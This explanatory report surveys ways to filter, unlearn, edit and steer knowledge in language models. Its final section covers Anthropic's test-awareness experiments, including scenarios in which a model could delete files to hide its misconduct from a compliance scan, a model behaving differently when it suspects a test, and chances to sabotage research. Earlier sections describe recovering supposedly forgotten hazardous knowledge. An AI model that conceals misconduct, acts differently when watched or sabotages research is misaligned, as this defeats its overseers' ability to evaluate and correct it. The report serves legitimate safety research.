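The slowdown is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute that ordinary training would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, it was over 7,000 with the stricter version and about 30 with document filtering. If a model's best size grows with the square root of its compute, as is usual, a slowdown of 7,000 makes the filtered model about as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model 84 times smaller, with some 21 million weights. The smallest model in the study had 61 million, so the 7,000 figure apparently comes from extending a trend line.

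In other tests, the filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on other subjects. Its written answers to medical questions were about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. Compared with a model treated with a leading unlearning method, it was also ten times as resistant to fine-tuning meant to restore the medical knowledge.

The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models, but results at 1.8 billion weights can't establish what happens at a trillion. Some earlier studies had found that a model with less exposure to toxic text is harder to train to refuse toxic requests. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine, where the filtered models learned to refuse better than the unfiltered ones.

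Interpretability also helped here, though not by editing the model. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to label tokens as medical or not, then used the labels to train a classifier that needs little compute. A list of a model's features may therefore help prepare the next model's training data, even if it is a poor tool for repairing the current model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot filtered data for a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing its weights in November 2026. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks. In the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a version without these measures.

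The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement, and Moonshot still published a model much better at hacking than Kimi K3.

K3.1 Pro may not have been fully retrained. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the models' similar size that K3.1 Pro has the same pretrained base as K3 and differs mainly in post-training. If so, the model still had whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining when the filtered training began. Moonshot also wanted to keep the model's general programming skill, and a model that writes and debugs code well already has much of what it needs to find flaws in other people's code. Hacking is probably harder to separate from programming than medicine is from biology.

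### Why filtering needs a target in advance

A filter acts on text before the model learns from it, so somebody must first name the subject, collect examples and train a classifier. If a developer discovers after pretraining that its model has learned too much about an unlisted subject, changing the filter won't remove that knowledge from the model. OpenAI had the same problem when it found the cause of the goblins after GPT-5.5 had started training.

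The choice of what to filter out is also fixed for everyone who uses the model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of a developer that wants one version that can discuss advanced virology, for a vetted laboratory, and another that can't. With filtering, the developer has to train two models. An edit to a finished model could avoid both problems if it really removed the knowledge.

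### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

The best-known methods for editing knowledge are ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, and its successor MEMIT. Both were designed to replace facts, not delete them. ROME changes one fact at a time, and MEMIT changes many at once.

Researchers first use causal tracing to look for where the model retrieves the fact. They run the model on an unfinished sentence, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", and record its activations. Then they garble the name, so that the model no longer answers "French", and put the recorded activations back one at a time. The activation that does most to restore the answer shows where to edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that this activation usually belongs to the last token of the name.

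At that place, a feed-forward matrix W turns an incoming list of numbers k into an outgoing list Wk. ROME treats k as a key that identifies the subject and Wk as the stored knowledge about it. To change the answer to "English", the developer searches for an output m that makes the model say "English", then alters W so that k produces m. The smallest change that does this is

Δ = (m − Wk) kᵀ / |k|²

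Suppose each list has two numbers and W leaves them unchanged. The key for Darrieux is (2, 1), and the output that gives "English" is (2, 6). The formula then gives an edit that adds 2a + b to the second number of any list (a, b). For Darrieux it adds 5, which turns (2, 1) into (2, 6) as intended. For a subject with the key (1, −2) it adds nothing. But for a subject with the key (1, 1), it changes the output to (1, 4), because that key points partly the same way as Darrieux's.

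To limit such damage, MEMIT and its relatives look for the Δ that minimises

Σ |(W + Δ)k_i − m_i|² + λ Σ |Δk_j|²

The first sum covers the facts to be changed. The second covers a sample of other text, on which Δ should have as little effect as possible, and λ sets the weight of this second sum. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers.

### Edits that ignore the word "not"

The key triggers the edit, and the model computes the key when it reaches the end of the name. This kind of language model reads from left to right, so nothing after the name can affect the key. The key is therefore identical in "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The "not" can affect only later parts of the model.

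Liu and colleagues tested nine recent editing methods on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The edited models correctly gave the new answer to the normal question, but they also gave it when the sentence ended in "is not". All nine methods failed in this way on all four datasets. When the researchers edited a model with the statement that a woman's language is *not* English, it also answered "English". The methods did much worse when the model had to say whether the new fact was true or false.

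Liu and colleagues compare such edits to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier mislabel it. In both cases, someone searches for the smallest change that produces a given output, whether or not that change is meaningful. Liu and colleagues think the earlier success rates were high because the tests contained no negative cases.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, found a related fault in MEMIT. When they asked a different question about the edited subject, three models ranked the new answer above the correct one in 70 to 75 per cent of cases. For the same question about a different subject, the figure was 18 to 21 per cent. The edit to Darrieux's language had worked more like an instruction to answer "English" to any question about her than like a change to one fact.

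Yet Ye and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion than Liu and colleagues. Most tests of editing make the model finish a sentence. When Ye and colleagues applied the same older methods to the latest chat models and asked complex questions in ordinary conversation, the models often used the new fact correctly. The researchers think this is because a good reasoning model can recall the edited fact as one step and combine it with other knowledge, so the edit doesn't have to cover every question.

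That helps a developer who wants to correct a fact, but it may hinder one who wants to remove a fact, since a model that combines knowledge well might infer the missing fact from what remains.

### Using fact editors to forget

Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried to delete facts with ROME by changing the answers to a meaningless word, "dummy". They used a benchmark of invented authors, which lets researchers train a comparison model that has never seen the authors to be forgotten. They edited a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, changing the answer to every question in a tenth of the benchmark.

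They also tested IKE, which puts examples of the desired answers in the prompt, and WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory. The table gives each method's best forgetting result, along with gradient difference, an unlearning method that trains the model to make unwanted answers less likely and other answers more likely. Forgetting is the p-value from a statistical test comparing each model with the one that never saw the authors. Above 0.05, the test finds no significant difference between the two. Utility measures performance on everything else.

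| Method | Forgetting | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Model that never saw the authors | 1 | 0.614 |
| ROME, answering "dummy" | 0.121 | 0.153 |
| IKE, giving wrong answers | 0.249 | 0.473 |
| WISE, giving wrong answers | 0.0000009 | 0.603 |
| Gradient difference | below 0.0000001 | 0.589 |

ROME passed the test for forgetting, but the model lost three-quarters of its usefulness. When Hossain and Kagal asked for more natural replacement answers, such as a polite statement of ignorance, the edited model often produced no answer. IKE did best overall, but it adds a prompt instead of changing the weights, so anyone who runs the model without that prompt gets the facts back. Hossain and Kagal also cite an earlier study in which Patil and colleagues could still recover facts deleted with ROME and MEMIT, both from the model's activations and by rewording questions.

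One reason for the damage may be that a single fact is stored across many neurons. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), 凤凰网's report on two Anthropic studies of neurons, states that for 15 of the 18 facts tested, deleting the fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. Some of those neurons also serve unrelated subjects. One neuron in an 8-billion-weight Llama model makes the answer "John" more likely both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about who wrote the fourth gospel. Removing that neuron to reduce the model's hacking knowledge could also damage its knowledge of the New Testament.

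A model may also give a wrong answer, rather than none, after a fact is removed. When the researchers altered the neurons that helped a model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges instead.

Sparse autoencoders allow a more selective edit, because the developer can suppress a feature only on text that activates it. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) report in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* that this made a model worse at answering harmful questions while keeping its performance on harmless ones.

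However, a low score on harmful questions doesn't always mean that a model has lost the hazardous knowledge. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines models that refine a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it token by token. Suppressing features strongly enough to lower accuracy also largely stopped these models from producing text, which would lower their scores on any subject. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) adds that feature edits and steering are based on the assumption that the sensitive information is concentrated in a few identifiable places. If it isn't, an edit can change what the model writes but leave the information in its activations.

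### Answers that are hidden but not gone

Most unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses the pretraining objective on the unwanted text, so that the model learns to make that text less probable. Others disrupt the model's activations whenever the unwanted subject comes up. Developers usually judge the result by scores on a test such as WMDP, whose questions each have four options. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent, so a score near that level makes the knowledge appear to be completely gone.

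In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget computer security. They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. According to 凤凰网, they tested 23 of these models on WMDP's 1,987 security questions in two ways. When the answers were lettered options, some models scored close to chance. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of each answer. On this test, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

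The knowledge was hidden in at least two ways. In some models, including those that looked most successful on the multiple-choice test, text about security set off a disturbance that disrupted later calculations. Shone and Dunlap liken this to a backdoor triggered by the subject of the text. In other models, the right answer emerged as the leading one in the middle layers and was overtaken only near the end. In several models, the researchers could recover some of the suppressed answers by reversing a very small part of the change.

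These results show that the usual test is a poor one, but not that the models had kept every skill, because picking the right answer out of four is much easier than carrying out an attack. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored at chance when they had to rank full answers, whereas most of the unlearned models failed this kind of test. The comparison is loose because the subject and the models differed, but it agrees with the fine-tuning results.

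Other researchers recovered knowledge without looking at neurons. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that models which had passed standard tests of forgetting still produced the information when researchers changed the questions or used strategic prompts. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3 per cent of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

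Further training restores removed knowledge even more effectively. In 2024, Deeb and Roger found that fine-tuning on some of the removed facts brought accuracy on others back to 88 per cent of its original level. The facts used for fine-tuning gave no clue to the others, so the model must have kept those. After reviewing this and similar work, Rathi and Radford conclude that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has learned it in pretraining.

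### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

If unlearning changes a model's outputs but not its underlying knowledge, a developer can keep the outputs and discard the weights. In distillation, a new model, the student, learns to imitate the probabilities that an existing model, the teacher, gives to every possible next token. For each position in the text, training minimises

Σ P_teacher(v) log (P_teacher(v) / P_student(v))

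where v runs over the vocabulary. The sum is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the teacher has gone through unlearning, its predictions about the unwanted subject are poor, and the student has nothing better to learn from. Whatever the teacher's weights still contain reaches the student only if it shows in those predictions.

Lee and colleagues proposed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). Rathi and Radford cite it as evidence that a student trained from scratch can match a model that saw only harmless data. To save compute, Lee and colleagues also tried starting the student as a copy of the unlearned model with random noise added to its weights. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but leaves the student more to relearn. At the strongest noise setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to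 80 per cent of the compute. The experiments used small models learning artificial language and arithmetic tasks.

For the 200-billion-weight model, 60 to 80 per cent of the $54 million spent on pretraining would be $32 million to $43 million. That is less than filtering the data and starting again would cost, but far more than an edit. The method's main advantage over filtering is that the developer can choose what to remove after the first model is finished.

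A student distilled from an unlearned teacher could also acquire some of the hazardous knowledge. The right answer still ranked first in many of the models that Shone and Dunlap tested, so those models' predictions contained information a student could learn. The more thoroughly unlearning changes every probability, and not only the final choice of letter, the less of this knowledge the student should learn.

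### Confining a subject to its own weights

With gradient routing, developers prepare for removal during pretraining, which makes it easier later. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio tested a version called GRAM, which adds a group of extra neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. The model learns from ordinary text in the usual way. On text about virology, for example, it still uses its general weights to make predictions, but training changes only the virology neurons. Those neurons therefore hold what the model learns from that text, and the developer can delete them afterwards or leave them in for trusted users.

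Gradient routing turns the weight edit into a simple deletion because the developer already knows where the knowledge is stored. With ROME, the developer has to search a finished model for knowledge that pretraining scattered through its weights.

The researchers used four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. Each subject's group can be kept or deleted, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 models. Deleting a group removed the subject about as well as filtering it out of the data, without harming general performance. The resulting models also resisted relearning about as well as filtered ones, whereas a little fine-tuning restored what an ordinary unlearning method had suppressed. These results held at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the gap between models with and without a group grew with size.

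Gradient routing may also cope better with labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a dangerous passage, the model learns freely from it. With gradient routing, once a virology group exists, the model may also use it for an unlabelled virology passage, so some of the new knowledge is stored there too. Rathi and Radford mention this as a possible advantage, not an established result.

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is "not sure it ever will". The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could do anything harmful. Some dangerous abilities may also be so bound up with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

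### Whether the middle routes save enough

The researchers disagree about whether filtering is expensive largely because they are counting different costs. Rathi and Radford call it inexpensive, which is true for a developer that is about to pretrain a model anyway, because the filter adds only a fraction of a per cent to the cost. Anthropic calls the cost of separately filtered models prohibitive, which is also true if each version needs its own run. Sixteen pretraining runs of the 200-billion-weight model would cost $864 million, compared with about $54 million for one run with removable groups.

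Few developers need sixteen versions, however. A developer that wants a public model and a second for vetted laboratories would save only one training run. If it wants just the public model, it would save none, and filtering would be simpler. Gradient routing also shares filtering's main weakness. The developer has to choose the subjects and label the text before training starts, so gradient routing can't help with a danger that somebody notices in a finished model.

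Distillation would save 20 to 40 per cent on a retraining run costing tens of millions of dollars, which is unlikely to persuade a developer that wasn't prepared to retrain. The case for it is stronger when the developer would distil anyway. Many companies train smaller, cheaper models on the outputs of their largest one, and an unlearning step beforehand adds little to the cost. The original model still has the hazardous knowledge, so the developer would have to keep its weights private.

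A developer that never publishes its weights may decide that hiding knowledge is enough, because outsiders can fine-tune the model only on the developer's terms and the developer can add classifiers that screen prompts and replies. Rathi and Radford object that people have found easy ways past such classifiers too. The case for hiding knowledge is much weaker when the weights are published, because a small amount of training can bring the knowledge back and nobody can recall the model.

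O'Brien and colleagues found that their models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when the prompt contained it, as it might if the model had a search tool. Circuit breaking, which only hides knowledge, gave some protection in these cases, so it can be worth adding even to a model that never learned the information. None of the defences they tested, alone or together, withstood attacks that combined further training with information supplied in the prompt.

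## Steering, fine-tuning and prompting tested on the same tasks

Most of the experiments so far left out a low-compute alternative to an internal edit, usually a short corrective fine-tune. A direct comparison has to test every method on the same model and task, with the same scoring. The main studies that do this use models with at most 9 billion weights.

### AxBench: adding a concept to a reply

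*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well prompting, fine-tuning and steering could work a named concept into replies to unrelated requests. It tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2 billion and 9 billion weights. The concepts came from the labels of the Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders, so each already had a feature that could be used for steering. The other steering methods and fine-tuning learned from up to 144 example replies per concept, half of them containing it. GPT-4o-mini wrote the replies containing the concept for less than $0.00006 each, so the data for one concept cost under a cent. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the request.

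Another language model then marked each reply 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept (c), whether it answered the request (r) and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single zero makes the score zero. A fluent reply about the Golden Gate Bridge therefore scores zero if the user asked for a recipe and didn't get one. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on five requests and tested the best strength on five others. The table shows scores averaged over the two layers.

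| Method | What it changes | 2 billion weights | 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text the model reads | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through training | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | A small trained add-on to the weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | Activations, along one averaged direction | 0.24 | 0.24 |
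| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, along one feature's direction | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The prompt and LoReFT did equally well on the smaller model, and the prompt was clearly best on the larger one. The prompt's score was half again as high on the larger model, while most of the other methods' scores hardly changed. The result for full fine-tuning is less certain than the rest because the researchers tried it on only 20 concepts.

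Editing activations can work better than the low scores of the last two methods suggest. LoReFT and ReFT-r1 also edit activations, but they find the edit by training, adjusting it until the example replies become probable. ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the averaging method, although both change activations along a single direction.

Averaging was much better at detecting concepts than at adding them. Its directions ranked a passage containing the concept above one without it about 94 per cent of the time, the best result of any method. Linear probes did almost as well at detection, but steering along their directions scored only 0.10. When the labelled examples were used to choose a better feature from the sparse autoencoder, its detection rate rose from about 70 to 92 per cent, but its average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Harabor and colleagues found the same gap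 between detection and steering with backdoors.

A direction that steers well may not represent the intended concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Changing an edit's strength can therefore change which behaviour it produces, so a developer has to test the exact strength they will use.

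### A rebuttal with better labels

The feature labels in AxBench came from an automatic method that tends to describe single words and miss broader ideas. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that this partly explains the low score of sparse autoencoders. Arad and colleagues later raised the score to 0.546 at one layer of the larger model by selecting features better, but this was still about half the 1.075 achieved by prompting.

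In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag each post with subjects such as "baseball", through the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model. If a feature was active on a large enough share of a post's tokens, they counted it as predicting a tag. They then measured how well each feature matched each tag with a version of the F1 score:

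F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts the feature picks out, FP is the number of posts without the tag it picks out, and FN is the number of tagged posts it misses. A feature that picks out 40 of 50 baseball posts and 10 other posts scores (2 × 40) / (2 × 40 + 10 + 10) = 0.8. The researchers adjusted the weight of FP so they could compare rare and common tags. They dropped tags with too few posts and features with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

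Steering with these features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, and matched it for several forums. Jørgensen and Hansen also clamped features instead of adding a fixed vector, but 100 random features with their old labels still did about as badly as AxBench had reported, so the improvement came mainly from the choice of features and labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe setting the strength separately for each feature as a change from AxBench, although Wu and colleagues report having set it separately for each concept.

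The comparison with LoRA is only approximate, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and didn't run it on their own concepts. Their concepts were simpler than AxBench's, and prompting scored higher on them, so LoRA might have done better too. Prompting still beat feature steering overall. Steering was almost as good at getting the concept into the text, so the remaining gap came mainly from fluency and from answering the request. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think this makes it less useful in a product than in research.

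Sparse autoencoders are worth their cost mainly when nobody knows what to look for. Labelling their features this way weakens the financial case for them, because someone must already have tagged texts with the relevant subject. A developer with such texts could average the model's activations on them to find a direction, or fine-tune on suitable replies, for far less than the $176,000 estimated earlier for one labelled layer. Stack Exchange users tag posts about baseball for free, but they don't tag subtle flattery. The method makes more sense if a developer already has the sparse autoencoder and can use one collection of tagged texts to label many of its features.

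Both studies measured how well a method adds a concept, so their results may not carry over to removing a behaviour. Suppose a model flatters the user whenever either of two numbers in its activation is above 3. Raising the first number to 4 produces flattery, so steering along that direction would do well on a test like AxBench. But setting the first number to zero would not stop the flattery when the second is above 3.

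Prompts may also be worse at removing a behaviour than at adding one. Developers train assistants to follow instructions, and "mention baseball" is an easy one. But in the hiring experiment, models kept a large racial bias under four instructions not to discriminate, while an edit to their internals nearly eliminated it.

### Filtering a fine-tune through features

A developer could also combine the methods, using fine-tuning to produce a change and interpretability to keep only the useful part of it. Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, tried this on a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on 3,865 number-theory problems, which took about four chip-hours, and recorded the change in the weights:

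ΔW = W_tuned − W_original

They then kept only the part of ΔW that lay along the directions of features specific to number theory. This discarded about 97 per cent of the update by size. Accuracy on number theory rose from 29.6 to 33.9 per cent, but the rise was not statistically significant. Sparse autoencoders with 16 times as many features kept only slightly more of the update and did not help.

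Lei and colleagues blame a mismatch between activations and weights. A feature's direction is an arrow in the space of activations, whereas a weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. A change to the matrix therefore involves both the part of the incoming list it responds to and what it writes to the outgoing list, and a single arrow can't describe both. In the formula that Lei and colleagues give, the amount kept for a feature with direction d depends on

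dᵀ ΔW d

which counts only changes that respond to d and also write along d.

Suppose each list has two numbers, and ΔW adds five times the first number to the second. ΔW maps (1, 0) to (0, 5) and (0, 1) to (0, 0). For features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the formula gives (1, 0)·(0, 5) = 0 and (0, 1)·(0, 0) = 0. The filter therefore removes the whole update, even though combinations of the two directions can describe every possible activation.

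The features were more useful for choosing which layers to change. For each feature, the researchers divided its average activation on number theory by its average activation on other subjects, and gave each layer the score of its highest-scoring feature. Fourteen of the 34 layers scored at least 4. In those layers they added the unfiltered update at 80 per cent strength:

W_new = W_original + 0.8 ΔW

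Accuracy on number theory rose to 39.4 per cent. The model also improved significantly in four of the six other branches of mathematics and did not get worse in any. Adding the update to all 34 layers, as in ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, gave only 30.0 per cent.

Selective editing beat only one particular fine-tune here, and that fine-tune barely improved the subject it was meant to teach. Much of the gain may also come from changing fewer layers, however they are chosen. A block of middle layers chosen by hand also gave a significant gain on number theory, and the researchers report no test with random layers. The result was also sensitive to the threshold, since raising it from 4 to 4.5 left 11 layers and no significant gain in any branch.

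It is less certain that filtering failed than the 97 per cent figure makes it seem. With 540 number-theory problems, a gap must be about 5.6 points to be significant on the researchers' test, so a rise of 4.3 points doesn't show that the filtered update had no effect. The 5.5-point gap between the filtered and unfiltered updates would also be slightly too small to be significant. But the unfiltered update did better in all seven branches, so the filter probably removed something useful.

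Such repairs can also interfere with each other. When Lei and colleagues added a second update at full strength, this one for counting and probability, accuracy on algebra fell from 61.3 to about 50 per cent.

### The edit that GPT-6 Astra wrote

When Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, reasons at length before answering, it often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. Its documentation mentions this fault. Stopping these loops is closer to an ordinary repair than adding a concept is.

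Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, 2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the model's mathematics by changing its weights without using gradients. Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the weights. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, and its score on an instruction-following test tripled. The share of its answers to the mathematics problems that reached the 32,768-token limit fell from 93 to 33 per cent.

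Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the edit step by step. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each consisting of a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It averaged the activations for each kind and took the difference, rescaled to length one, as the loop direction u. Then it changed columns of the feed-forward output matrix W in two layers:

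w_j′ = w_j − α(uᵀw_j)u

With α = 1, this edit permanently removes a direction, as described at the start. Applied to every column in both layers, it raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9 to 33 per cent, whereas editing along a random direction gave 12.5 per cent. Stronger edits worked better, and Astra settled on α = 6, applied only to the 64 columns per layer that contributed most to looping. At this strength, the edit reverses a column's score along the direction instead of removing it. In the toy model, where u = (0.6, 0.8), it turns a column (3, 4), which has a score of 5 along u, into (−15, −20), which has a score of −25.

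Takehi and colleagues present the result as the beginning of a new way to program models. Researchers at the University of California San Diego showed that it is a form of steering. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), they note that the edit pushes activations along a fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the current activation. If z is the list coming into the matrix, the new output is

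W′z = Wz + (v·z)u

where v_j is −α(uᵀw_j) for the edited columns and zero for the rest. Unlike in ordinary steering, the multiple of u varies from token to token, so the push gets stronger when the edited columns contribute more to looping.

Wang and colleagues found that the edit worked better when they trained the vector that sets its strength. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real answers did. Barry saw a smaller difference. The model scored 51.7 per cent on MATH-500 with Astra's direction and 47.8 per cent with one found from its own text.

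Astra found the direction in 15 minutes but spent about eight hours choosing the columns and the strength. Barry replaced this search with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The program finds the v with the smallest total Σ|v_j| that pushes looping tokens away from u by at least a set amount and hardly moves productive ones. Solving it twice, at about a minute each time, gave an edit that changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's. In the same tests, Barry's edit scored 51.7 per cent and Astra's scored 50.9.

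### Simpler ways to stop the loops

Qwen's developers ship the model with long reasoning switched off. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent test in which the unedited model scored 44 to 52 per cent with this default setting and the same token limit. Switching off long reasoning therefore worked about as well as editing the weights. Qwen also had a fault for Astra to repair, looping, which the researchers' prompt had mentioned as a possible problem. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent.

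Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, added the missing comparison with fine-tuning. He had Qwen solve training problems with long reasoning switched off, kept the correct answers and rewrote them as examples of completed reasoning. He then trained only the weights with the largest gradients. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the original model scored 15.4 per cent. Training 1,398 weights on 50 examples took about two minutes on one chip and raised the score to roughly 40 per cent.

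Training the same number of randomly chosen weights on the full set of examples gave only 16.3 per cent. But with 139,750 weights, slightly more than Astra changed, a random choice worked about as well as a careful one. So changing only a tiny fraction of a model's weights doesn't prove that an edit is precise.

Syed also compared the repairs under the conditions that Takehi and colleagues used, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The table counts only answers that were finished and correct.

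| Repair | Correct (%) | Ran out of tokens (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 52.1 | 32.0 | 21,966 |
| Fine-tune of 1,398 weights | 45.7 | 11.5 | 6,861 |
| Fine-tune of 139,750 weights, half strength | 46.7 | 42.9 | 16,230 |
| Astra's edit plus that half-strength fine-tune | 62.2 | 8.2 | 11,523 |

Astra's edit beat fine-tuning only when the token limit was above about 16,000. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the edit scored 6.7 per cent and the smaller fine-tune 39.5 per cent. The edited model finished fewer answers, but 77 per cent of those it finished were right, compared with 52 per cent for the fine-tuned model. Combining the edit with fine-tuning did best, although Syed chose half strength by comparing three settings on the test problems themselves. Quarter strength scored 59.8 per cent, so the combination didn't depend on that exact setting.

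Part of the fine-tune also worked as steering. Many of the changes were to weight columns that multiply four inputs in the first three layers, and these inputs hardly vary from token to token. If such an input is always about 2, changing its column by Δ adds about 2Δ to the activation at every token, just as a steering vector would. Syed trained only those four columns, then replaced the result with three fixed vectors added to the original model. In this case, fine-tuning was a quick way to find good steering vectors, which scored 45.8 per cent on 96 problems, compared with 42.7 per cent for the trained columns.

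Both repairs may have had side effects. With long reasoning switched off, the mathematics score fell from 41.0 to 37.2 per cent after Astra's edit, and a programming score fell from 34.1 to 29.3 per cent after the larger fine-tune, though both drops could be due to chance.

### Repeating the edit, and trying a larger model

In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra edit Qwen models in 16 runs on mathematics, science, medicine, programming and following instructions. Three attempts to improve the 0.8-billion-weight model's mathematics score raised it by 29.5, 5.0 and 27.3 percentage points. The best attempt changed 1,023 weights and the worst changed more than a million. In six of the 16 runs, Astra couldn't confirm that any edit helped and kept the original weights.

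The edits helped a Qwen model with 9 billion weights much less. That model already scored 97.7 per cent on MATH-500, and the edit Astra tried lowered this to 97.35. The edits Astra kept, for following instructions, scientific problems and scientific programming, raised scores by 1.5 to 3 points.

The best method therefore depended on the task. Prompting worked best for adding a concept, and fine-tuning selected layers worked best for number theory. Changing a setting was the simplest fix for looping. When the model had to reason at length, fine-tuning worked better under a tight token limit, and Astra's edit worked better under a generous one.

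All these models are far smaller than the ones that leading developers sell, so the results may overstate how useful internal edits would be on a large model. In AxBench, prompting improved greatly from the smaller model to the larger one, but simple steering did not. Astra's largest gains came from a small model with an obvious fault, and a developer's main product is less likely to have a fault that a single direction can fix.

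## How AI developers use internal edits on their own models

The companies that build the largest models have the weights, chips and interpretability researchers to try any of these edits. Anthropic has described in detail one kind of edit, which suppresses a model's awareness that it is being tested. The company uses it to find out how the model behaves without that awareness, not to repair the model.

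### A perfect score that was hard to believe

Developers usually publish a new model with a system card, a report on how they tested it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a test using 100 invented scenarios that tempt an AI system to misbehave. In one, the model learns that a compliance scan could expose its own misconduct, and that it can delete the files first without leaving a record. The previous model, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in none. But Sonnet 4.5 remarked more than 80 per cent of the time that the situation looked like a test, so it might behave differently in real use.

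The researchers first exaggerated the difference between the two models. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. They combined the scores as

amplified = new + α(new − old)

If Sonnet 4 gives a token a score of 1 and Sonnet 4.5 gives it 2, amplification with α = 1 raises the score to 3. The amplified model mentioned tests more often, and often earlier in its reply. It was also blunter, and sometimes began a correction by offering the user a "reality check". Anthropic thinks the bluntness probably reflects its work against sycophancy, which could make a model rude if taken too far.

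### Suppressing 14 directions

To test whether awareness affected behaviour, the researchers collected 14 directions that might represent it, ten of which were features of a sparse autoencoder. Four of these features had become more active on such tests as training went on, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content". The researchers found the other six features less systematically, for example by looking at which ones were active when the model mentioned a test.

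The remaining four directions each came from a single pair of prompts. In each pair, one prompt stated that the assistant was being tested through a simulated conversation, and the other stated that it was talking with a user. The direction was the difference between the activations on the last tokens of the two prompts. The researchers then steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token. The table shows the results on three sets of tests.

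| Test | Replies mentioning a test, before the edit | Misbehaviour before | Highest misbehaviour after | Sonnet 4, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | over 80% | 0 | 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0 | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | no figure given |

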